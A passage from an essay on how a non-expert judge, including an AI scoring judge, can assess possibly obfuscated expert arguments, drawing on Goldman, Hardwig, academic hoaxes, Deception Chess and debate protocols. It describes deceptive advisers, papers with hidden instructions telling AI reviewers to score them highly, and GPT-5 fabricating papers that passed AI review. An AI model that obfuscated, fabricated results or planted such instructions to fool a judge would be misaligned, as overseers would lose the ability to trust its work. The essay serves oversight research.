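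Nguyen's evidence does not show how large this harm is. It comes mainly from case studies of numerical targets, such as rating charities by how little they spend on overheads, or efforts against sex trafficking by the number of convictions. Asking an expert to explain one step is much less demanding than holding them to such a target. Nguyen also accepts that oversight can do more good than harm, particularly when the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned.

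Honest experts with a clear explanation can still lack the space to give it, so Barnes and colleagues could not simply fail every ambiguous debater in their short physics debates. Splitting a long argument into small claims that a judge can assess tends to make it more ambiguous, because each claim loses the context that clarified it.

### Penalizing only avoidable opacity

Asking for a clearer version first, as courts do, would have helped in those debates. Barnes and colleagues suggest asking the debater who says the water rises whether "displacement" includes that of the air. Either answer exposes the flaw in the argument. An honest debater can answer such a question without damaging their case, so an evasive answer is much better evidence of obfuscation than the original ambiguity.

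Dishonest debaters did try to evade questions. In one early debate, the honest side asked what would happen if the ice varied in density. The other side stalled by asking what that meant, then asked a question of its own. Barnes and colleagues later proposed putting such questions to a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy would not know which answer had since become convenient. Developers can copy an AI model this way. For human debaters, the team suggested using a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, but had not tested this.

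If the answer is still opaque, the judge can ask another expert in the field for a plainer version. If the second expert can write one without losing anything important, the first probably could have too, and a penalty is reasonable. If neither can, the judge should still score the claim by how often such claims turn out to be right, but has no reason to score it lower. The judge can also ask whether the conclusion would change without the difficult passage. If it wouldn't, the passage was padding. Some debate protocols have a related test, in which the conclusion must still hold if the judge's estimates of the individual steps are slightly wrong.

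The penalty should be only large enough to make obfuscation unprofitable. As in the worked example, a harsher penalty hurts honest experts more without deterring anyone else. The judge should also limit the number of requests, as the court in Atlanta does. Otherwise an obfuscating expert can keep submitting new versions until the judge accepts one, while an honest expert puts more and more effort into explanations.

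Experts who say "I can't explain this" should also score no lower than they would for an opaque argument. Otherwise they have a reason to invent an explanation, as Nguyen fears. Obfuscating experts will say it too, so it should not earn a higher score either. American law similarly lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but Judge Learned Hand's court held in 1942 that this right to suppress the truth is not "a privilege to garble it". Deversi and colleagues note that once a defendant chooses to testify, most American courts let prosecutors cross-examine them on every issue relevant to the trial.

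When an expert produces a clearer version, the judge should raise the score only if it can check the new version, because laypeople tend to trust easy-to-read writing too much. An AI model can rewrite an answer in seconds, so avoidable difficulty is less excusable in its answers than in a human expert's. But it can invent a plausible reason just as quickly.

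## Deferring to the expert

A judge that defers doesn't ask for an explanation, so nobody has a reason to invent one. In the worked example, this policy did worst because the judge believed every obfuscator. Yet people defer to doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters every day, and usually benefit.

### Why deferring can be rational

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends deferring to experts. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct, but after struggling with first-year calculus he suspected that he could never follow the evidence for it. He argued that his belief was still rational because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's evidence is about the expert, for example that she has studied the question for years. Someone who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder beliefs, because nobody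 has time to master more than a few subjects.

Scientists defer to one another for the same reason. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues got a particular number in the paper.

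Hardwig lets laypeople raise objections but thinks only experts can judge whether they are any good. A layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right. By this standard, neorich should have believed the printed answer to the ice puzzle even if the argument about the weight of air still seemed convincing.

A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert seems to be lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. He says that when the experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on a non-rational basis.

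### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman thought that a layperson facing two rival experts could sometimes do better than that. He listed five kinds of evidence that might show which one to trust:

- the arguments the experts make and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- credentials, and other ratings by people who know the field
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

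An obfuscating expert can fake all five, though some take more work than others.

### Watching how the argument goes

One way a judge can learn from experts' arguments is through what Goldman calls direct justification, where the judge has grounds to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Laypeople can rarely do this, because much of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, Goldman's term for statements that only specialists can assess.

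Goldman calls it indirect justification when the judge watches how the experts perform and infers which of them knows more. Suppose one physicist answers every objection, while the other leaves several unanswered. The judge cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but the best explanation for the difference may be that the first physicist knows the subject better, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a coached witness can give those too.

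An obfuscating expert can appear to argue well by always having something to say. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, points out that counting replies does not distinguish experts from quacks, and that counting only good replies requires expertise the judge lacks.

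As in Scott Alexander's case of the convincing cranks, the strength of this evidence depends on a ratio, here how often honest experts answer every objection compared with how often obfuscators do. If honest experts do so 80% of the time and obfuscators 75%, a judge who starts out thinking an expert is as likely to be honest as not should raise that probability only to about 52% after seeing every objection answered. Honest experts may even succeed less often than obfuscators, since they sometimes have to say that they don't know. The judge could treat an objection as the critic's testimony that something is wrong, but it would then have to decide whether to trust the critic.

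### Counting experts

If most other experts side with one physicist, the judge might go with the majority. Goldman objects that this can count the same opinion many times. In his example, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. Once the judge knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no new evidence.

He proves this with Bayes' rule. Let *X* mean that the first expert believes a claim, *Y* that the second does, and *H* that the claim is true. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds of the claim by

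$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. This holds even for a second expert who agrees only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

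Suppose the judge starts at 50% and each expert, working alone, is right 80% of the time. The table shows how much a second opinion adds if the second expert sometimes copies the first.

| Who supports the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 | 80% |
| That expert and one who always copies | 4 | 80% |
| That expert and one who copies half the time | 6 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 16 | 94% |

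Two independent experts therefore outweigh a guru with any number of followers who always agree with him. If the two oppose him, the judge should be 80% confident that they are right. An expert who obscures his arguments can gain a lot by recruiting followers if the judge only counts the people on each side.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's non-independence principle is not true in general, that its proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that siding with the majority of experts is often reasonable. A follower can add evidence by having chosen the leader well. Suppose the judge thinks the first expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or hopeless (right 50% of the time). That expert's word raises the judge's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 70%.

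The judge then learns that a second person, who knows nothing about the claim but something about experts, has decided to believe whatever this expert says. This person would follow 80% of good experts but only 20% of hopeless ones. The expert is now 80% likely to be good, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 82%.

Goldman's formula still applies here, because the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true. But the judge can no longer ignore people just because they copy someone else, and needs to know how they chose whom to copy. If the judge had already taken that choice into account, the follower's agreement would add nothing.

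Coady argues that Goldman's principle is partly true, drawing on what economists call information cascades. If people form opinions in turn and can see what earlier people decided, the third person may sensibly copy the first two even if their own evidence points the other way. Everyone after that may do the same, so agreement among a hundred people can depend on the opinions of the first two.

A judge often does not know whether the experts copied one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the judge should then assume the experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties.

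Levy adds that scientists have to rely on one another, so some dependence is healthy, and it takes knowledge of a field to see when there is too much. An obfuscating expert can use this to attack a real consensus. Climate contrarians, for example, call the climate consensus groupthink, and a layperson cannot easily show that they are wrong.

Grundmann considers agreement among experts the best guide, but acknowledges that relying on it is circular, since the judge must first know who the experts are. He proposes that the judge start by trusting the way science selects its members, and stop trusting it on learning that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

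### Credentials and interests

Goldman counts a degree or an academic post as a kind of agreement, because established experts have certified that the holder knows the field. An obfuscating expert doesn't need to forge credentials, since lasting disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who helped industry campaigns spread doubt. Such campaigns also set up their own institutions and prizes.

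Real credentials can also lead people to accept a claim that makes no sense, as when the editors of a cultural studies journal published a physicist's deliberate nonsense in 1996.

An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues compared studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the judge learns little from a favorable result if the group reporting it almost always reports favorable results, but it learns a lot when that group reports an unfavorable one.

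An expert who is obfuscating can seem impartial by admitting a few small faults. Funders can hide their influence too. Levy notes that it takes expertise to see why the tobacco industry's research money was corrupting when government grants were not. Climate contrarians accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and the accusation has some force because scientists do need grants and prestige.

### Track records

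Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps answering such questions correctly in advance, people who don't understand the method can still tell that it works. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine out of thousands that cures the patient. The judge can also extend some trust to people these proven experts train or vouch for.

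Many claims never become this easy to check. Grundmann points out that history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions, and that physicists often confirm their predictions through laboratory results that laypeople cannot read. Even a car mechanic's record is less informative than it looks. In Levy's example, brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A juror usually cannot look up a witness's record.

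A swindler can also fake a record of correct predictions. Suppose he writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, and repeats this until he has made ten predictions. One person has seen him be right ten times in a row, and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people.

Some experts can be truthful until they have enough to gain from lying. An expert who is right about 99 small matters and lies about one large one still has an accuracy record of 99%.

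Records can mislead even when they are complete and honest. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once, updated their beliefs with some random error, and was scored on how well they had predicted the toss. Everyone could see all the scores. In one version the scientists used only their own tosses, while in the other they also averaged in the opinions of those with the best records, the most selective listening only to the top 5%.

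In Huang's simulation, listening to the best performers made the community less accurate and made a scientist's standing a worse guide to their accuracy. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few people. A simulation with one coin cannot show how often this happens in real science, but it shows that a judge who trusts the most admired scientists may be relying on early luck.

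### Should the judge stop trying to choose?

Levy concludes that laypeople should stop trying to settle disputes between experts. An expert who passes judgment on questions in another field is doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are usually unreliable there, and laypeople should expect to do no better. Yet to use Goldman's list properly, a layperson has to answer specialist questions about whether a reply was good, whether experts agree too readily and whether a funding source distorts research.

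Levy accepts that people use the evidence on Goldman's list, but thinks they use it to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the experts they employ, and someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its experts. Both are checking credentials, so telling them to check more carefully won't help whoever started with the wrong institution. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by making reliable news sources more prominent, much as trade associations once made it safer to buy from strangers.

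His argument works best for long public disputes. He reasons that if a track record could have settled the climate change debate for everyone, it would have done so already. The argument is weaker for a judge scoring a new paper or AI model, because perhaps nobody has looked at the track record yet.

The judge may also have to give a score even if it can't choose well between the experts. If neither their arguments nor the evidence about the experts themselves favors one side, the judge can keep its prior, which is close to what Hardwig recommended when experts disagree.

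### What jurors and judges do

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, found no systematic study of how people choose experts, so they turned to the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. People consider whether the source had access to the facts, has been right before, has the majority's support and has a reason to be careful, much as Goldman advised. But they also ask whether the message fits what they already believe, which is a poor test in a subject they don't know.

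Jurors seem to rely on an expert's credentials when the testimony is hard to follow. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied the complexity of one scientist's testimony and the strength of his credentials. Stronger credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what he said.

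This evidence is modest, with only 13 or 14 people for each version of the trial. If the finding holds up, an expert with an impressive CV gains in two ways from obfuscating, because jurors miss the errors and also give the CV more weight.

An expert's CV may deserve less weight than jurors give it. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* notes that jurors find experts more credible when the experts describe their qualifications and experience, although research shows that experience does not always make people more accurate. Cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

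Trial judges have more practice than jurors, and *Daubert* gave them criteria to apply. According to a summary by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, a judge should ask whether a test could prove the theory false, how often the technique gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, whether it has passed peer review and whether scientists generally accept it.

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about these criteria. Only about 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Most understood peer review and general acceptance.

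Goldman noticed that those two criteria let a judge rely on other scientists' opinions. The judges therefore understood how to defer much better than how to assess the science themselves. Studies of published rulings support this, since judges who were supposed to be applying *Daubert* still relied mostly on general acceptance.

### Deception Chess

Chess players find out whether they trusted the right expert, which jurors seldom do. In 2023 a small group of online players set up chess games in which a weaker player took advice from stronger ones, some of whom secretly wanted that player to lose. The group wanted to learn whether people could safely use advice from AI systems that understand a problem better than they do and might be deceiving them.

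*Deception Chess* is an account of the first game, written by Zane, one of the advisers. Alex played against a chess program with advice from Zane, who was honest, and from two deceivers, without knowing which adviser was honest. Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that the honest adviser was aphyer, one of the deceivers.

Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. When Zane recommended a queen move, aphyer warned that the queen might get trapped. Aphyer thought this danger was made up and that the warning would push Alex into a weaker move. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the attempted lie may have saved Alex from a losing blunder. Later Zane suggested a sacrifice that he believed would win easily, but Alex turned it down because it looked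 suspicious.

Alex had mainly judged the moves instead of the advisers, and trusted a move more when all three advisers recommended it. That was sensible even though two of the three were deceivers, because unanimous advice always included Zane's honest opinion.

In the second game the player was new to chess and the gap in skill was larger. Near the end, a deceiver urged him to make a capture that the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. He was running out of time, made the capture at once, and lost. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture had been lying. When he learned that there were two deceivers, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

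Alex misjudged the advisers and won, while the second player identified both deceivers and lost. These results are only suggestive, because the group played just two games and confusion over chess notation also hurt the second player. They fit the idea that a judge who can partly assess the advice is safer than one who can only assess the adviser, but the ability to assess the advice is the first thing a judge loses as the gap in skill grows.

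### When deferring is safe

A passenger who doesn't know how to fly can safely defer to an airline pilot because everyone can see whether planes land, the pilot wants to land safely too, and investigators who don't work for the airline examine crashes. Deferring is safest when outcomes become visible, the expert's interests match the judge's, and several independent sources agree. Visible outcomes help most because they let the judge discover whether it was wrong about the expert's interests or the independent agreement.

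A non-expert can see the outcomes of some kinds of AI work. A program runs or crashes, a forecast comes true or doesn't, and a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof. Levy remarks that he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working properly or has broken down and is producing obvious nonsense, though he has little hope of understanding how it works. But when ChatGPT gives a fluent wrong answer about history or medicine, it can look just as if it is working properly.

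The model's interests, if that is the right word, depend on how its developers trained it. If they trained it on judges' scores, its interests match the judge's only where judges can recognize a correct answer.

Independent opinions are also hard to get from AI models. Copies of one model resemble Goldman's guru and followers more closely than any group of people does. If ten copies agree, the judge can mostly rule out a random slip, but not a mistake they all learned in training. Models from different companies are more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. The judge should treat them as experts who sometimes copy each other.

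A model's good record on checkable questions does not make up for the judge's inability to follow its argument. Training could correct the model's mistakes on those questions, so the model will probably do worse on questions that can't be checked. Developers also replace models often, and a new version may be less reliable than the one that earned the record.

The judge can get a fairer record by randomly choosing some of the claims it cannot follow and paying specialists to settle them, without the model being able to tell which were chosen. If 90 out of 100 are right, the judge can defer to the model on similar claims by scoring them at about 0.9. It should repeat the check whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

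## Testing the judge with planted nonsense

The judge's record needs checking as well as the expert's. One way to check it is to give the judge arguments that someone else knows to be flawed and count how many it accepts. Hoaxers have done this to journals and lecture audiences since the 1970s, usually without permission. Most of them left out the other half of the test, which is to submit sound arguments that are just as hard to follow.

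### Sokal's hoax

In spring 1996, the American cultural studies journal *Social Text* published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. The article claimed that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at extremely small scales, has progressive political implications. Three weeks later, Sokal announced that it was a parody.

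In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal explained that he had wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' politics. His spoof article claimed, for example, that quantum field theory confirmed the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's speculations. It also linked feminism to the axiom of equality in set theory, which states only that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Sokal expected any undergraduate physics or mathematics major to recognize the spoof. The quotations from famous scholars were all real, and he invented only the argument that connected them.

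In an email forwarded to a mailing list (Windward, 1996), Andrew Ross, one of the editors, wrote that they had found Sokal's article "a little hokey" from the start. By his account, they took it for a physicist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy, and thought this might be worth encouraging. They would have rejected it as sophomoric or outdated if a humanist or social scientist had sent it. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. When he resisted, they decided he was a difficult author and set the article aside. Some months later, while planning an issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute about social critiques of science, they decided the article would fit there.

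His co-editor Bruce Robbins was blunter. In *Reality and Social Text* (1996), he denied that the editors had liked the jargon, but admitted that they had been too eager to welcome "a conveniently-credentialled ally". He conceded in *On Being Hoaxed* that they should have shown the article to a physicist. In *Belittled Magazine*, looking back after thirty years, he recalls that only four people read the article before publication, and all four were in favour.

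Sokal disputed parts of Ross's chronology. He added in *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* that the editors' explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident.

By their own account, the editors weren't trying to judge whether Sokal was right, so they weren't deferring to him as a patient defers to a doctor. The journal had no outside referees, so nobody who understood the physics had to approve the article. But the editors could have turned it down without a physicist's help. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, the doctoral student Teri Reynolds argued that they should have refused it even if the physics had been right, because its author had made no effort to be understood. Reynolds was in effect recommending a penalty for opacity, and accepted that it would also apply to an author whose science was correct.

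The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that scholars have to trust one another's sincerity, so a hoax proves little. In the same collection, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel agreed that referees must trust reports of experiments, since they usually cannot verify them. But Sokal had reported no experiment, so the editors only had to judge an argument that was entirely on the page.

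### Later hoaxes

Fish's objection works better against a larger hoax in 2017 and 2018. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (not the Boghossian who defended Sokal) wrote 20 papers and submitted them under pseudonyms to journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". According to Times Higher Education, journals had accepted seven of the papers when the hoax became public, and four of those were already online. Another seven were still under consideration, and the hoaxers had given up on six.

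One of the accepted papers claimed to report observations of dogs and their owners in city parks. The hoaxers had invented the data, which a referee could not have discovered by following the argument more carefully. *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, a critique by the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz, found that the hoax papers were more likely to be accepted if they claimed to be based on empirical data. Journals that researchers cite more often, or those with higher impact factors, were more likely to reject the hoaxes.

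It is also unclear whether every accepted paper was wrong. One paper proposed fat bodybuilding as a sport, which Cole's *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* lists among the ideas the hoaxers considered "ludicrous". One academic who read it came to agree with many of the field's arguments. An argument can be sound even if its author doesn't believe it, so a tester needs other evidence that it is flawed.

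The journalist John Bohannon planted clearer flaws in 2013. For the journal *Science*, he sent versions of one paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. *Stones Glass Houses Etc* (2013), a blog post, quotes his account of the two main errors. The treated cells received the molecule in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, but the comparison cells did not receive that liquid, so the alcohol could explain the result. In the second experiment, which tested the molecule with radiation, the comparison cells received no radiation.

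Of the 304 journals, 157 accepted the paper, 98 rejected it, and the rest made no decision. Only 36 submissions drew comments about the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Many of the journals may not have read the paper, so the sting mostly measured whether they reviewed papers at all. Bohannon did not send it to subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse.

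Bohannon's result makes it harder to use the other hoaxes against the humanities. Of the science journals that reached a decision on his plainly flawed science paper, 62% accepted it. The grievance studies hoaxers had seven of their 13 decided papers accepted (54%), and they could send a rejected paper to another journal. Bohannon's sample included many journals that would print anything for a fee, so the two rates are not comparable and don't show which field has the lower standards.

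Other gatekeepers have accepted text that had no argument. In 2005 three MIT students released SCIgen, a program that assembles random computer science papers with graphs and references. The publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers in 2014, and by 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé had found 243 published ones. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers editors rejected, so these counts do not give an acceptance rate.

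Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested listeners in 1970 with the "Dr. Fox" lecture. They hired an actor to speak on mathematical game theory in medical education, and coached him to use contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks. In person and on film, he impressed most of the 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and others who heard him. The experiment had no equally charming lecture with real content for comparison. Ware and Reed Williams added one in 1975, when they varied both how much content a lecture had and how expressively the actor delivered it. Students' ratings reflected the content better when the delivery was flat.

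### Rejecting what was good enough before

Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested for the opposite error in 1982. They took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognized three. Of the other nine, the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

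This looks like the reverse of Sokal's hoax, with good work failing because its authors had no reputation, but ordinary disagreement between reviewers could also explain it. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had decided at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so they could not separate the two explanations. Some of the articles may also have had serious flaws, in which case the mistake was to publish them the first time.

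### What half a test can show

A hoax measures only how often a journal accepts flawed papers. Suppose one journal accepts 40% of flawed papers and 80% of sound ones, while another accepts 30% of both. A hoaxer who submits only flawed papers will conclude that the second journal is stricter, even though acceptance there is no evidence that a paper is sound, while acceptance by the first journal doubles the odds. To compare two fields, a hoaxer would need to submit sound papers as well as flawed ones, equally obscure in both fields.

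Sokal called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" from the start. In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) agreed that publication alone proved little. It showed that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty, not that cultural studies was nonsense or even that its standards were generally low. He thought a mainstream journal in the sociology of science would almost certainly have rejected the article. He considered the article's content more important evidence, because the silliest passages were quotations from respected scholars.

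Boghossian and Nagel defended a stronger conclusion, arguing that the errors were so elementary that only incompetence could explain the editors' decision. Their argument works for one set of editors, because a single acceptance disproves the claim that they would never print anything so bad. It does not establish an acceptance rate or support a comparison with editors whom nobody tested.

*Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018) calls the grievance studies project a "reflexive ethnography" and describes a year spent working inside the scholarship the project criticized. If the project is defended as ethnography, the reviewers' praise and requests matter as much as the number of acceptances. Their comments can show why a particular paper got through, but without comments on sound papers it is hard to know whether reviewers treated the nonsense any differently.

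### The arithmetic of a full test

A full test needs both kinds of argument. Suppose a tester plants 50 flawed and 50 sound arguments of equal difficulty, and the judge accepts 20 of the flawed ones and 30 of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the rate for sound arguments divided by the rate for flawed ones:

$$\frac{30/50}{20/50} = 1.5.$$

Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 0.70 (odds of 2.33 to 1) to 0.78 (3.5 to 1). A rejection multiplies the odds by (20/50)/(30/50), or 0.67, which lowers the same prior to 0.61. This judge's verdicts provide some evidence, but its acceptance of a claim doesn't justify a score of 1.

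If the judge accepts 20 of 50 real arguments and 20 of 50 nonsense ones, the ratio is 1. Its verdicts then carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.70 whatever it decides. The same judge would look fairly strict in a hoax, which submits only nonsense, because it would reject 60% of the submissions.

With only 50 of each, these estimates are rough. The judge in the first case accepted 60% of the sound arguments and 40% of the flawed ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

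$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.098,$$

so an approximate 95% interval runs from 1 to 39 points. The interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.0 to 2.3, which means that an acceptance could leave the prior at 0.70 or raise it to 0.84. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time.

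The second result is just as uncertain. A judge that accepts 20 of each could have a true ratio from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the test does not prove that its verdicts are worthless. With 500 arguments of each kind and the same rates as in the first case, the interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 1.7. That test would require reading 1,000 difficult arguments, which an AI judge can do but few human judges would.

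Planting the arguments in pairs, each made up of a sound argument and a copy with one altered step, gives more information for the same effort. Suppose the judge accepts both versions in 18 pairs, neither in 18, only the sound version in 12 and only the flawed version in 2. It still accepts 30 sound arguments and 20 flawed ones. But if it could not tell the versions apart, it would be equally likely to favour either one in the 14 pairs where it accepts only one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then occur only about 1.3% of the time.

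### AI reviewers

Tests like this are becoming more urgent because AI models already write many reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as entirely AI-generated. At another conference in 2025, some papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to score them highly, a simple form of judge hacking.

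Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested AI reviewers without such tricks. They had GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented results and three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, review them. They first ran the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and set the passing score so that the reviewers would accept about 32%, as the conference had.

The invented papers did at least as well. Those that claimed dramatic improvements passed 67% of the time, or 82% with a slightly lower passing score. If an invented paper is about twice as likely to pass as a real one, acceptance is evidence that a paper is invented. A 0.70 prior probability that a paper was genuine would fall to about 0.52 after the reviewers accepted it.

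A reviewer who sees only the text can do little about numbers that are false but consistent, as with the invented dog data. One set of papers instead contained a proof with a subtle gap, which a careful reader could in principle find. These papers passed 35% of the time, close to the rate for real submissions.

The reviewers often flagged a problem and accepted the paper anyway, as some of the editors in Bohannon's sting did. Depending on the type of paper, o3 raised integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of its reviews, and between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged still got a passing score. Telling the models to look for fabrication while reviewing raised the share of papers flagged by at least one model from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted from 28% to 44%.

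Jiang and colleagues then ran something close to the full test, with 50 real and 50 invented papers. The models had to classify each paper as at risk of being fabricated or not, either as part of a review or as their only task. The last column below is the likelihood ratio of a warning, calculated from the two rates.

| Model and task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | A warning multiplies the odds of fabrication by |
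|---|---|---|---|
| o3, with a review | 82% | 45% | 1.8 |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% | 2.0 |

When the models also had to write a review, o4-mini flagged none of the invented papers and 8% of the real ones, and GPT-4.1 flagged nothing. When they only had to check the papers, a test using only invented papers would have ranked o3 first, because it flagged 98% of them. But o3 also flagged 84% of the real papers, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio of invented to real papers flagged, but it flagged only 12 invented and 6 real papers, and the true ratio could be from about 0.8 to 4.9.

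The result for o3 with a review is better supported, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.5. When o3 did not flag a paper, the odds that it was genuine tripled, which would raise a prior probability of 0.70 to 0.88. Its warnings therefore contained information that the panel's scores did not use. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrules the warning. With this version of o3, a senior reviewer would have to look at almost half of the genuine papers.

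These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026 and could not run code or search the literature, so current reviewers may do better. Nobody checked that the real submissions were sound. The test measured whether the models could tell invented papers from real ones, which is easier to establish than whether a paper's argument works.

### Planting the arguments

To measure how a judge responds to arguments, the tester should start with sound ones that specialists have checked and the judge cannot look up. The tester then changes one step in a copy of each, keeping the style the same, and asks another specialist to confirm that the change breaks the argument. Both versions should name the same author. Otherwise the judge may be reacting to credentials, as the editors of *Social Text* did when they welcomed a physicist as an ally.

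The judge should not know which arguments are planted, but it can agree to the test in advance, which answers much of Fish's complaint about deception. Airports already test their X-ray screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to some of the bags on the screen, and the screeners know this happens but not when.

Testing a judge on an even split of sound and flawed arguments is efficient, but it can make the judge look more alert than it is in ordinary work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If flawed arguments are rare in practice, the tester should scatter the planted ones among the judge's normal cases, even though collecting enough of them takes longer. The tester also needs new arguments for each test, especially for an AI judge that developers may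 have trained on the old ones.

A judge that does well on altered steps may still fail against an expert who hides errors more skilfully than the tester. The tester can make the test harder by including arguments for conclusions known to be false. The tester can use these even if no specialist can find the faulty step, because scoring the judge only requires knowing the right answer. But a judge working alone has little chance of rejecting an argument for the right reason if specialists can't find the flaw.

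## Bringing in an opponent: who wins when no flaw is found

A judge who cannot find the flaw in an argument can let an opponent look for it. In a debate, the opponent can narrow the dispute to a step so small that the judge can check it without following the rest.

### Deciding a large dispute with one small check

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ (a little over a million), when there are really 82,025. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice must also say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

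After 20 splits the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Besides that check, the judge has only had to do some addition. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and Bob could not have won.

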